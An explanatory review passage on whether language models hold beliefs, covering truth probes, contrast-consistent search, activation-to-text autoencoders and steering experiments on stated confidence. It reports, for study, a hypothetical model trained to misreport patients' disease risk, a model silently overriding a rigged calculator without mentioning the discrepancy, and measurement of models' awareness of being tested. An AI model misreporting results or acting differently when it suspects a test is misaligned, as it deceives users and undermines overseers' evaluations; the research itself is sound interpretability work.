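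### Branching a model's reasoning

Smolin and Wilder made part of this dispute measurable. They took 30 cases from each subject and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times without committing to a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five separate times to get a probability, which produced 25 probabilities per case. If belief belonged only to the model, the probabilities shouldn't depend on which piece of reasoning they came from.

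The shared reasoning explained about half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case. For example, suppose that one piece of reasoning leads to answers of 20 and 40 per cent, and another to answers of 40 and 60 per cent. The two group averages, 30 and 50, each lie 10 points from the overall average of 40, and each answer lies 10 points from its own group's average. Differences between the groups and differences within them then each contribute half of the variance.

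A share of one half does not show how large the differences are. All 25 answers could lie between 58 and 62 per cent, and then it would hardly matter whether we spoke of the model's belief or the conversation's. So Smolin and Wilder also tested how well the answers predicted one another. They produced 20 pieces of reasoning per case and put all 16 prompts to the model after each. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers that followed another, but answers that shared their reasoning were generally better predictors, sometimes by a wide margin. Conversations with the same model thus begin with similar beliefs about a case, and those beliefs can diverge as the model reasons.

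Part of this result may arise because all the continuations start from the same text. A text that leans towards kidney disease will push any competent reader that way. Podolak and Verma found that a second model could reconstruct a model's confidence from its reasoning alone. Repeating the branching experiment with a different model writing the continuations would help test this explanation. If the new continuations clustered just as tightly, most of what looks like the conversation's belief would be in the transcript, and Beckmann and Butlin's stored internal states would matter less.

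Longer conversations can produce larger changes. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, recorded models' positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them debate another model for ten rounds, then asked again. GPT-5's stated position changed in 54.7 per cent of cases and the action it chose in 40.6 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 24.9 and 40.0 per cent. Each debate on a safety question paired models that had disagreed on it, so these rates are probably higher than for ordinary questions. Random variation between runs seems unlikely to explain most of GPT-5's change, since its stated positions on political questions shifted by only 1.7 per cent after it did some research.

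Geng and colleagues use "belief" for what a model states or does, so their results do not show whether the debate persuaded GPT-5 or only led it to write what fitted the conversation. Either way, predicting its next action would require knowing what had been said. Congdon goes further, arguing that if a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's apparent beliefs, they are context-bound predictions and not a psychological state. That seems right for the villain case but is less convincing for the kidney patients, where a good deal of agreement remained across different pieces of reasoning.

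It may be best to attribute some beliefs to the model, some to a conversation and some to a character. A model's readiness to say that Paris is the capital of France comes from training and appears in nearly every conversation, so it makes sense to attribute that belief to the model. A credence of 0.7 that a particular patient is ill depends on the notes a doctor has just pasted in, so it belongs to that conversation. Another conversation with the same model may involve no credence about the patient. To check whether two characters share a belief, someone could adapt Smolin and Wilder's test by inferring z from the answers a model gives as the ordinary assistant and using z to predict the model's answers as a Victorian doctor. If the predictions failed while each set of answers remained consistent, the two characters would not share a belief in the sense that this method can measure.

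## Studies that read truth from a model's activations

The drug company's model, trained to write "2 per cent" for patients at real risk of kidney disease, could pass any test based on its answers alone. But the network still processes a patient's notes before it answers, and information about the risk might remain in its activations. Since 2022, researchers have looked for a pattern in activations that separates true statements from false ones, hoping to use it to identify a model's beliefs regardless of what the model writes.

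### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, the kind of small separate model that read the board position from Othello-GPT. A researcher collects a large number of statements whose truth is settled, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and runs the network on each. She records the activation at one layer for the last token. Information in these networks flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token is the first place where the network has the whole statement. The probe receives these numbers but never the words. In its simplest form it computes

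p = σ(θ · φ + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where φ is the activation, θ is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and b is a constant. The function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and b so that p is high for true statements and low for false ones.

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and training produced weights of 2 and −1 with b = 0. A statement with the activation (1.5, 1) would score 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2, which gives p = 0.88. A statement with the activation (−1, 1) would score −3, which gives p = 0.05. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a statement's activation lies. The researcher then tests the probe on statements it has not seen, preferably about other subjects, because a probe trained only on statements about cities may have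 learned a pattern that holds only for them.

Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on labelled sentences in 2023 and reported high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the sentences contained no negations. When they added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the layer and the training method. The probes did badly even after some training on other negated sentences. A probe that detected whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, and ignored "not", would score about the same, because it would give a statement and its negation the same verdict and get exactly one of them right. The network may still have represented somewhere which statements were true, but these probes did not detect it.

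Adding negated sentences to the training data is easy, but other properties are harder to separate from truth because researchers can use only statements they can label with confidence. This excludes "humans have free will" and most claims about the future of the economy. A probe that detected expert opinion, or what is easy to confirm online, would pass nearly every test on the remaining statements. Such a probe would resemble the human simulator in Christiano and colleagues' vault example, which is right only where people are right.

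Choosing a probe by its accuracy also builds in the experimenter's view of what is true. Suppose a model has mistaken beliefs about 10 of 100 statements. A probe that read its beliefs perfectly would score 90 per cent, but one that tracked textbook opinion might score 97 per cent, and the researcher would keep that one. Training has the same bias, since the algorithm penalises the probe for correctly reading the model's mistakes.

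Herrmann and Levinstein defend using accuracy by comparing it to Davidson's interpreter, who has to assume that a stranger is mostly right. The interpreter starts with simple questions, such as whether there are chairs in the room, rather than with monetary policy. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a system should reasonably believe after reading most of the internet. They plan to establish a method on true beliefs and then use it to find false ones. The plan is sensible, but researchers can't use labels to check the second step, because they would need to know which false beliefs the model has. This is one reason to run experiments that plant false beliefs in a model.

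### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already tried to avoid using labels, because labels written by people could contain the same mistakes that a model learns from human text and human raters. They relied instead on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They expected few features inside a network other than truth to follow this rule. Their method also ignores the model's answers, so they hoped it would find what a model knows even when the model writes something else.

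The method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The activations for the two texts differ because the last words differ, but also, perhaps, because one text is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". A probe then computes p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" text is true. Training minimises the average, over all the questions, of

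L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1. By itself it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything, so the second term requires one of the two probabilities to be close to zero. For the question about cats, some possible outputs have these penalties:

| p⁺ ("Yes" is true) | p⁻ ("No" is true) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
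|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

After training, the probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is 0.85, which counts as yes.

The penalty is zero if a probe assigns a probability of 1 to "cats are mammals" and 0 to "cats are not mammals", and also if it assigns the reverse. The method therefore sorts questions into two groups without determining which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever assignment of "yes" and "no" to the groups made it more accurate, although they also describe a way to identify the "yes" group without labelled data by using conjunctions.

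The formula also makes the method unsuitable for measuring credences. Suppose the network represented "cats are mammals" with a credence of 0.7. A probe that matched this credence would output 0.7 for the statement and 0.3 for its negation, and would incur a penalty of 0.09. Outputs of 1 and 0 would incur no penalty. At best, the method identifies which answer the network represents as more likely.

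Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search on six models, all now very old, using ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had already been trained on most of these sets. For the other five, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, after correction for any bias towards one answer, and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. The method's accuracy also varied only about half as much with the wording of the prompt as that of the models' own answers.

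One of their experiments tested whether a model can have knowledge that its answers don't show. They began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, to lead the model to answer wrongly too. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This is what we would expect if the model still had the right answers and was imitating the bad examples. However, the examples did not mislead most of the other models, so the result depends largely on UnifiedQA.

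### Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the formula does not single out knowledge. Take any feature that divides questions into two groups, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if the number is even and 0 if it is odd, and suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its penalty is

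[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

because the first bracket is zero and so is either h or 1 − h. A probe that counts letters gets a perfect score.

They also proved a version for probes with intermediate outputs. Start with any probe and any arbitrary way of answering the questions. Wherever the two disagree, replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The new probe gives the arbitrary answers and has exactly the same penalty. (The proof uses a corrected formula, because the original slightly favours low probabilities. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 have a penalty of 0.05, but their mirror images, 0.1 and 0.8, have a penalty of only 0.02.)

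These proofs do not show that training would find such a probe. A probe this simple can detect a feature only if the network represents it along a direction, and there is little reason to expect a network to represent the number of letters that way. Burns and colleagues could reply that truth is one of the few features a network does represent this way. Whether training finds truth then depends on which features are most prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this experimentally.

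They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and made contrast pairs by ending each prompt with "positive" or "negative". With ordinary prompts, the probes identified the sentiment of the reviews well. Then they added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and many of the probes now distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. The 50 probes in each condition differed only in their random starting values, so chance determined which feature each probe found.

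Nobody would add such words to real data by accident, but real data often contains people's opinions. In the next experiment, each prompt said that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion and could no longer classify the reviews. In another experiment, the probes had to classify encyclopedia entries by topic, and the prompt described Alice's general outlook without giving her opinion on each entry. Nearly half of the probes learned to predict what she would think about entries on companies, although the probes classified entries on other topics fairly well.

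In the experiment with Alice's stated opinions, the prompt said that everyone agreed with Alice and always copied her answers, and it ended with the words "I think it is". A network that predicts text should predict that such a speaker will repeat Alice's opinion, so the probes may have correctly read what the speaker was about to say. This explanation does little to defend the method, because reading activations was meant to separate what a speaker will say from what the network has worked out, and the drug company's model would also, in a sense, be speaking for someone else. Plots of Chinchilla's activations showed that they encoded both the tone of the review and Alice's opinion, but Alice's opinion was more prominent.

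*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts in a pair, the final word, and that the method then assumes the next most prominent difference is knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues found that a standard statistical technique, which only looks for the direction along which the activations vary most, made similar predictions. They cite an estimate by Emmons that this technique is 97 to 98 per cent as effective as contrast-consistent search. The method's effectiveness therefore seems to come mostly from the contrast pairs, and very little from the logical consistency that was supposed to identify truth.

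Labels would prevent the mistake about Alice, because her randomly chosen opinions match the right answers only half the time. But textbook opinion nearly always matches the right answers, so labels bring back that problem. Labels or logic alone leave too many candidates, which is why the requirements should be combined.

### What a belief would have to do

Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for measurable internal states that play something like the role of belief in the network. They propose four requirements for a state to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

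They require accuracy because true beliefs should help to explain why a model performs well. A supposed belief state that was mostly wrong about simple facts, with no effect on the model's performance, would not help to explain that performance. The failure with negated sentences shows why accuracy on one set of statements is not enough.

That failure is also a reason to require coherence. If a probe indicates that a model is confident that Paris is in France, it should also indicate that the model rejects "Paris is not in France". It should score "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same, and it should work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". As with reported probabilities, researchers can test this on questions nobody can answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd. Contrast-consistent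 search shows that coherence alone is too weak a requirement. A probe could be fairly coherent while tracking what most Westerners believe, or what is true in a well-made novel.

A state is uniform if the same method of reading it works for cities, numbers and medical patients. Without uniformity, we could not use a method's success on questions with known answers to judge whether it works on the questions people most want to ask. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and they allow that better tools may reveal it in a network that now seems to lack it. This makes uniformity a strange condition on belief itself. A doctor's belief about kidneys does not depend on whether a scanner finds it in the same place as her beliefs about bridges. Uniformity is easier to defend as a condition on measurement, which is mostly how Herrmann and Levinstein use it.

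Last, the network must use the state, together with other information, to produce its output. A probe can accurately read information that the network computed but did not use, so researchers test for use by altering the state and checking whether the output changes, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT.

All four requirements concern a model at a single point in time. People's beliefs also tend to persist and to change in an orderly way in response to new evidence, but Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to require this of a model. They think probing techniques are still too crude to compare a model's beliefs before and after it learns something.

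### Directions of truth

The main evidence against uniformity comes from Marks and Tegmark, who in 2023 looked for directions that separate true statements from false ones. One of their methods subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, the direction sometimes differed even between closely related statements, such as affirmative and negative sentences about cities. Marks and Tegmark considered the hypothesis that a model represents truth separately for different types of statement, with no feature common to all of them.

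An invented example shows what such a difference can and can't establish. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first, a, is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. The second, b, is 1 if the city named in the sentence is in the country named and −1 if it is not.

| Statement | Truth | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | False | −1 | −1 |
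| Paris is not in Spain | True | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | False | −1 | 1 |

In this imaginary network, subtracting the false activation from the true one for positive sentences gives the direction (2, 2), so the probe's score depends on a + b. This score separates true and false positive sentences perfectly, but it can't distinguish true and false negative sentences because a + b is always zero for them. For negative sentences, the same subtraction gives (2, −2), which is at right angles to the first direction. The number a tracks truth for both kinds of sentence, and a probe trained on both could find it.

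Different directions for different sentences therefore do not prove that a network lacks a general representation of truth. Finding such a representation may still be difficult, since Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe did badly even when its training data included some negated sentences. The best layer to probe may also vary, as Marks and Tegmark found that probes worked better at later layers as sentences became more complex. This makes sense if a network must evaluate A and B separately before it can evaluate "A and B". A method that took this into account might reliably read the truth of both simple and complex sentences.

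Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama to defend false beliefs in character, but those beliefs still scored low on a truth probe. If the probe tracks scientific opinion, the scores could have stayed low even if the model had come to believe in Darwin's aether, because scientists reject it.

A probe's output also need not be the network's credence, though both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose 100 statements produce almost the same activation and 70 of them are true. A probe trained on them with a proper scoring rule will output about 0.7 for each, even if the network treats all 100 as certain. The 0.7 is then the probe's forecast, like the forecasts Damani and colleagues obtained from a second model that judged the first model's answers.

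An internal quantity that rises and falls with the strength of the evidence would be a better sign of a degree of belief. Shai and colleagues found such quantities in networks trained on artificial sequences, for which they could calculate the correct probabilities. Nobody can calculate what a chatbot's credence should be from everything it has read, but experimenters can change the evidence and check whether a measurement moves in the right direction, as recent work on translating activations into words has done.

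### Translating activations into words

A probe answers only the question its designer had in mind. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method developed at Anthropic that produces a written description instead. It uses two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one of the tokens in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The measure of success is

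1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it makes no errors. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The verbaliser writes nonsense at first because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained it on summaries of ordinary texts. They had asked another Claude model to write these summaries as an account of what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. The later training does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable.

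The descriptions have nevertheless led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions indicated that the network represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it answered. One such user had mentioned vodka, but the descriptions mentioned Russian before the model reached that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They suspected that the training data contained questions translated into English with the answers left in the original language, and they later found such data. A probe for true and false statements would probably not have revealed this mistake about the user, because nobody had thought to ask about it.

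In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied on its own result. A separate method that traces which internal features influence an answer supported this account. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model wrote the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that it noticed the discrepancy then and had not planned to deceive anyone.

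Their most thorough study concerned whether a model believes it is being tested. They acknowledge that they cannot compare the descriptions with the model's true belief, because nobody can observe it, so they changed the circumstances in ways that should strengthen or weaken the belief. They picked 50 tokens at random from the model's replies in each conversation and obtained a description for each token. They counted a conversation as showing awareness of a test if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned one.

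By this measure, awareness appeared in 4 per cent of conversations from Anthropic's own everyday use of its coding tool, and both of those conversations were about designing tests. Awareness exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of the 16 tests examined, including seven where the model never wrote that it suspected a test. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more like ordinary requests, the measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance. The measure also changed as expected when they altered the model's activations.

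These results are good evidence that the descriptions respond to something like the model's suspicion, but they do not measure its strength. Suppose each token had an independent 2 per cent chance of producing a description that mentioned a test. With 50 tokens, the procedure would find awareness in 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent, of conversations. With ten tokens it would find it in 18 per cent, though the model would be no less suspicious. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a figure of 20 per cent does not mean the model assigns a 20 per cent probability to being tested. On one test, the descriptions revealed less awareness than the model's own writing, partly because few of the 50 tokens fell near the passage where it expressed its suspicion.

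Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test might prompt it to connect clues it had not connected before, and it might not answer honestly. The verbaliser receives only one activation, so it has less opportunity to draw new conclusions from the conversation. But it is still a capable language model, and it could add an inference that the original model never made. A simple probe has much less capacity to do that.

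### Descriptions that are false

Many of the statements in these descriptions are wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the description might name a source that the passage never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the version trained on Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of statements about the general theme fitted the text, compared with 28 per cent of statements about a particular person or thing and 24 per cent of statements about a detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes, and they found that statements which recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They could check this only for statements about the text, so it is less clear that the same advice works for statements about what the model is thinking.

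An experiment reported in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* suggests that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a largely accurate description. The experimenters used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and rather old model, and trained one verbaliser on ordinary summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. The reconstruction score was 0.70 with the first verbaliser and 0.68 with the second, even though 99.3 per cent of the second verbaliser's statements did not fit the text. Training for reconstruction also reduced the share of the first verbaliser's statements that fitted the text, from 21 to 7.6 per cent.

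False descriptions can work because the last paragraph usually quotes the token that produced the activation correctly, even when the rest is invented. A verbaliser that started from summaries containing only this last paragraph reached 0.67. False statements may also form a code. If the verbaliser wrote about dogs whenever the text was a recipe, the reconstructor could learn that "dogs" stands for recipes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. That is good evidence against codes based on particular words or their order, but it doesn't rule out codes based on meaning, since a description that wrongly mentioned dogs would still mention them in French.

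Training for reconstruction removes some kinds of falsehood. When the experimenters taught a verbaliser to end every description by demanding the destruction of Carthage, the demand disappeared within 100 rounds of training, because it took up space and carried no information about the activation. Other irrelevant falsehoods are likely to disappear too, but one that varies with the text can survive. The Opus 4.6 descriptions are much more truthful than those from Qwen, the small model, so Qwen's rates probably don't apply to them. The experiment still shows that a good reconstruction score is not enough to make a description trustworthy.

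Activation oracles have different weaknesses. They are language models trained to answer a researcher's questions about an activation, such as whether the model knows it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built oracles that gave confident but invented answers, and rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by about 10 per cent. They also think that a question encourages invention by suggesting a possible answer. If a researcher asks whether a model takes its user to be Russian, the oracle can guess, so a description that mentions Russian unprompted is better evidence.

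Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which identifies the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The lens relies on calculations of how small changes at one layer would affect later ones. The original version averages these calculations over many positions in many texts, some of which add a lot of noise. The new version groups similar activations, calculates separately for each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor results. In preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. But identifying a concept does not establish what the model believes about it. If the lens showed "kidney disease" while a model read a patient's notes, a doctor could not tell from this whether the model thought the patient had the disease, had ruled it out, or was only considering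 it.

Such tools are becoming more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Some of Anthropic's monitors for deployed models already use translations of activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not think the tools are reliable enough to be the main safeguard. For now they are most useful for suggesting explanations that researchers can check by other means, such as the search of the training data for mistranslated Russian questions.

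## Studies that change internal states and watch the answers

*Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that a state a probe can read may have no causal connection to the model's output. To find out whether a model uses a state, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

One method is steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers v to an activation h:

h′ = h + αv

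where α sets the strength. Usually v is the average activation in one group of cases minus the average in another, such as confident and unconfident answers. Another method, swapping, replaces an activation with the one the network computed at the same point in a different run. Blocking instead interferes with attention, the mechanism by which the computation at one token draws on the activations of earlier tokens. Researchers set one of these links to zero, so that no information passes along it.

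Imagine a network that has answered a question and must now write "likely" or "unlikely" to rate its answer. Two tokens after the answer, J and K, each store the number 1 if the answer seems good and −1 if it seems bad. The last token reads J and ignores K, and the probability of "likely" is σ(2J), where σ is the same function that a probe uses. These are the results of changing a run in which the answer seems good:

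| Change | J | K | Probability of "likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Add −2 to K | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |
| Add −2 to J | −1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Swap in J from a run with a bad answer | −1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Block the link from J to the last token | 1 (unread) | 1 | 0.50 |

A probe could read the rating perfectly from J or K, but the network uses only J. If the last token could fall back on K, blocking J would not change the answer, even though the network normally relies on J. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a state is unused. A successful intervention can also mislead, because a large enough change in any direction disrupts a network. Careful experimenters therefore compare its effect with that of a change of the same size in a random direction.

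### Where a stated confidence comes from

Podolak and Verma found that reasoning improved a model's confidence reports, and inferred that the model had no stored confidence to look up. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used all three kinds of intervention to look for stored confidence. In most of their experiments, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers, answered trivia questions without reasoning. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and a request to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with a colon, after which the model wrote its rating.

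Information flows only forwards, so at the line break the network has processed the answer but not the request for a rating. If it worked out its confidence only when asked, there would be no confidence at the line break to change. Kumaran and colleagues built a steering direction from 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance", all of them correct. Adding this direction at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also changed the ratings, but at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect, although a probe could read the model's confidence there too, as with K in the imaginary network.

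They then replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other answers, which reduced the model's confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at the line break, at layer 25 alone, recovered 24.3 per cent of the lost confidence. Restoring the activation at the next token recovered none. In the swapping experiment, they gave an answer with a high rating the line-break activation from an answer with a low rating, or the reverse. The rating moved towards the donor's, and it moved more than when both answers had similar ratings. Since the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, this is good evidence that the activation carries confidence as well as content.

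For the main blocking experiment, they used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked link | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| From the question and answer to the final colon | About 10% |
| From the token after the line break to the final colon (control) | About 10% |
| From the line break to the final colon | About 21% |
| From the answer to the line break | About 20% |

The link from the answer to the line break mattered most at layers 22 to 28, and the link from the line break to the colon at layers 30 to 36. So the network seems to form its confidence from the answer, store it at the line break and retrieve it at the colon.

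These results count strongly against the hypothesis that the model evaluates the question and answer from scratch at the final colon, but they don't rule out a contribution from the tokens in between. With the original prompt, which had more than a hundred such tokens, blocking all attention to the answer changed 70 per cent of the ratings. When only the line break could attend to the answer, 40 per cent still changed, so a good deal of information must normally take other routes. Kumaran and colleagues accept that the stored confidence is the dominant mechanism but not the only one. They also call the computation automatic, which may be too strong, because the prompt begins with an answer that it says the model gave earlier, and this could itself trigger an evaluation.

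The line break played the same role in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics and general multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering, restoring or swapping the activation at the line break also changed the ratings. Replacing it with an average did not, apparently because the end of the reasoning held much the same information. So the network does store a confidence, at least for short factual answers, but forms it only once it has an answer to evaluate.

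### What token probabilities leave out

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's ratings come from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, rather than repeating the output probabilities of the answer's tokens. They summarised those probabilities in six ways, including the average, the lowest and the first, which together accounted for 10 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Adding the activation at the line break accounted for another 38 per cent. Steering just before the answer, at the point that produces its first token, had no effect on the rating.

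The steering result supports this conclusion better than the 38 per cent does. That figure comes from a probe at layer 40, well after the layers where changing the line break had most effect, so it may include information that the rating does not use. Token probabilities are also a poor measure of a model's uncertainty. A model could divide its probability between "Cambridge" and "Cambridge, England" without being uncertain about the city. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, would be a fairer comparison. The separate evaluation was also no more accurate than the average token probability, which was higher for the right answer in 75 per cent of random pairs, compared with 71 per cent for the rating.

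### From confidence to decisions

If an internal state is a credence, changing it should affect choices as well as ratings. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes a steering experiment in which Gemma 3 27B could abstain from any of 500 multiple-choice questions by choosing a fifth option. Without steering, it abstained on 28.2 per cent. The rate rose to 66.5 per cent under the strongest steering towards low confidence and fell to 7.0 per cent under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

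The effect is large but hard to interpret because of how the experimenters chose the direction. They compared questions where the model gave its best answer a much higher probability than abstaining with questions where the gap was small. The resulting direction might represent confidence, or just a tendency to answer instead of abstaining. A further analysis attributed 67 per cent of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26 per cent to a change in the rule for when to abstain. But the model abstains exactly when abstaining has the highest probability, so a measure of confidence that includes the probability of abstaining is almost a measure of the decision itself.

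Kumaran avoided part of this problem in Gemma 4 31B by taking directions from activations recorded before the prompt mentioned abstaining. One direction contrasted high and low written confidence ratings, and the other contrasted high and low output probabilities for the chosen answer. Kumaran removed what the two had in common, and steering along the remainder of either one changed how often the model abstained. So the part of written confidence that does not match the answer's probability can also influence a decision.

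It is less clear that this part is a degree of belief. A probe on the activation just after the answer could distinguish an answer the model later abstained on from one it later committed to in 94 per cent of pairs, but could distinguish a right answer from a wrong one in only 66 per cent. Along the direction that predicted the decision, the answers formed two clusters, and the smaller contained 15.7 per cent of them, close to the 15.3 per cent on which the model abstained. This looks more like a decision already made than a credence, which we would expect to vary more smoothly. Kumaran also applied the steering at the end of the later prompt, where the model chooses whether to abstain. That shows that the direction matters at the moment of choice, but not that the earlier state caused the choice.

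### Probability or preference

A signal that guides decisions might express how strongly the network favours an answer without expressing how likely that answer is to be right. Neuroscientists have a standard for telling these apart, called statistical decision confidence. Suppose an observer must say which of two patches has the higher contrast. The true difference is Δ in favour of one patch or the other, with equal probability, and the observer receives noisy evidence d, equal to the true difference plus random noise with standard deviation s. The sign of d determines the choice. If the noise follows a bell curve, the probability that the choice is right is

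P(correct | d) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2Δ|d| / s²)]

so stronger evidence means a higher probability. The theory predicts that the choices and the signed evidence will both follow the true difference, and that among equally difficult cases, those with a larger |d| will more often be right. Its most distinctive prediction is the "folded X". As the task gets easier, confidence should rise for right answers and fall for wrong ones, because noise can rarely push strong evidence far onto the wrong side. With s = 1, the averages are:

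| True difference Δ | Share of errors | Average \|d\| when right | Average \|d\| when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested whether the difference between the logits of two answers behaves like d. They changed the pictures instead of the activations. A network computes the same logits every time it processes the same picture, so they varied irrelevant details, such as the positions of the shapes, to serve as noise. On the contrast task, the size of Qwen 2.5 7B's logit difference rose with stimulus strength for right answers (a slope of 8.08) and fell for wrong ones (−1.11). This pattern, the folded X, appeared in all but one of the combinations they analysed across four models and three visual tasks. It also appeared when two of the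 models judged which of two cities had more people, although Qwen was right only 61.8 per cent of the time.

This pattern did not appear when models answered questions about blurred scenes. Right answers still had larger logit differences than wrong ones, but the differences for wrong answers did not shrink as the pictures became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues don't count this as a failure, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the theory makes no definite prediction. That is reasonable, but it leaves unclear how to apply the standard to a task as complicated as diagnosis.

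The folded X is evidence of more than a rough preference, because a score that mixed in irrelevant considerations would not generally produce it. But the logit difference could still measure the strength of the evidence rather than the probability of being right. In the formula, evidence of strength Δ = 1 gives an 88 per cent chance of being right if the noise level s is 1, but only 62 per cent if s is 2. A signal that ignored the noise level would pass all four tests at either level. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that, to distinguish the two possibilities, they would have to vary the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength.

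One of their results suggests that either the model's probabilities are inaccurate or it doesn't use them as instructed. They told a model to withdraw its answer to the contrast question unless the answer had at least a 60 per cent chance of being right. The model withdrew 87.7 per cent of its answers, although 91.2 per cent of the withdrawn answers were right. The answers it kept were right 99.95 per cent of the time, so it was very good at picking out safe answers. But a model with accurate credences that followed the instruction would have kept most of the withdrawn answers too.

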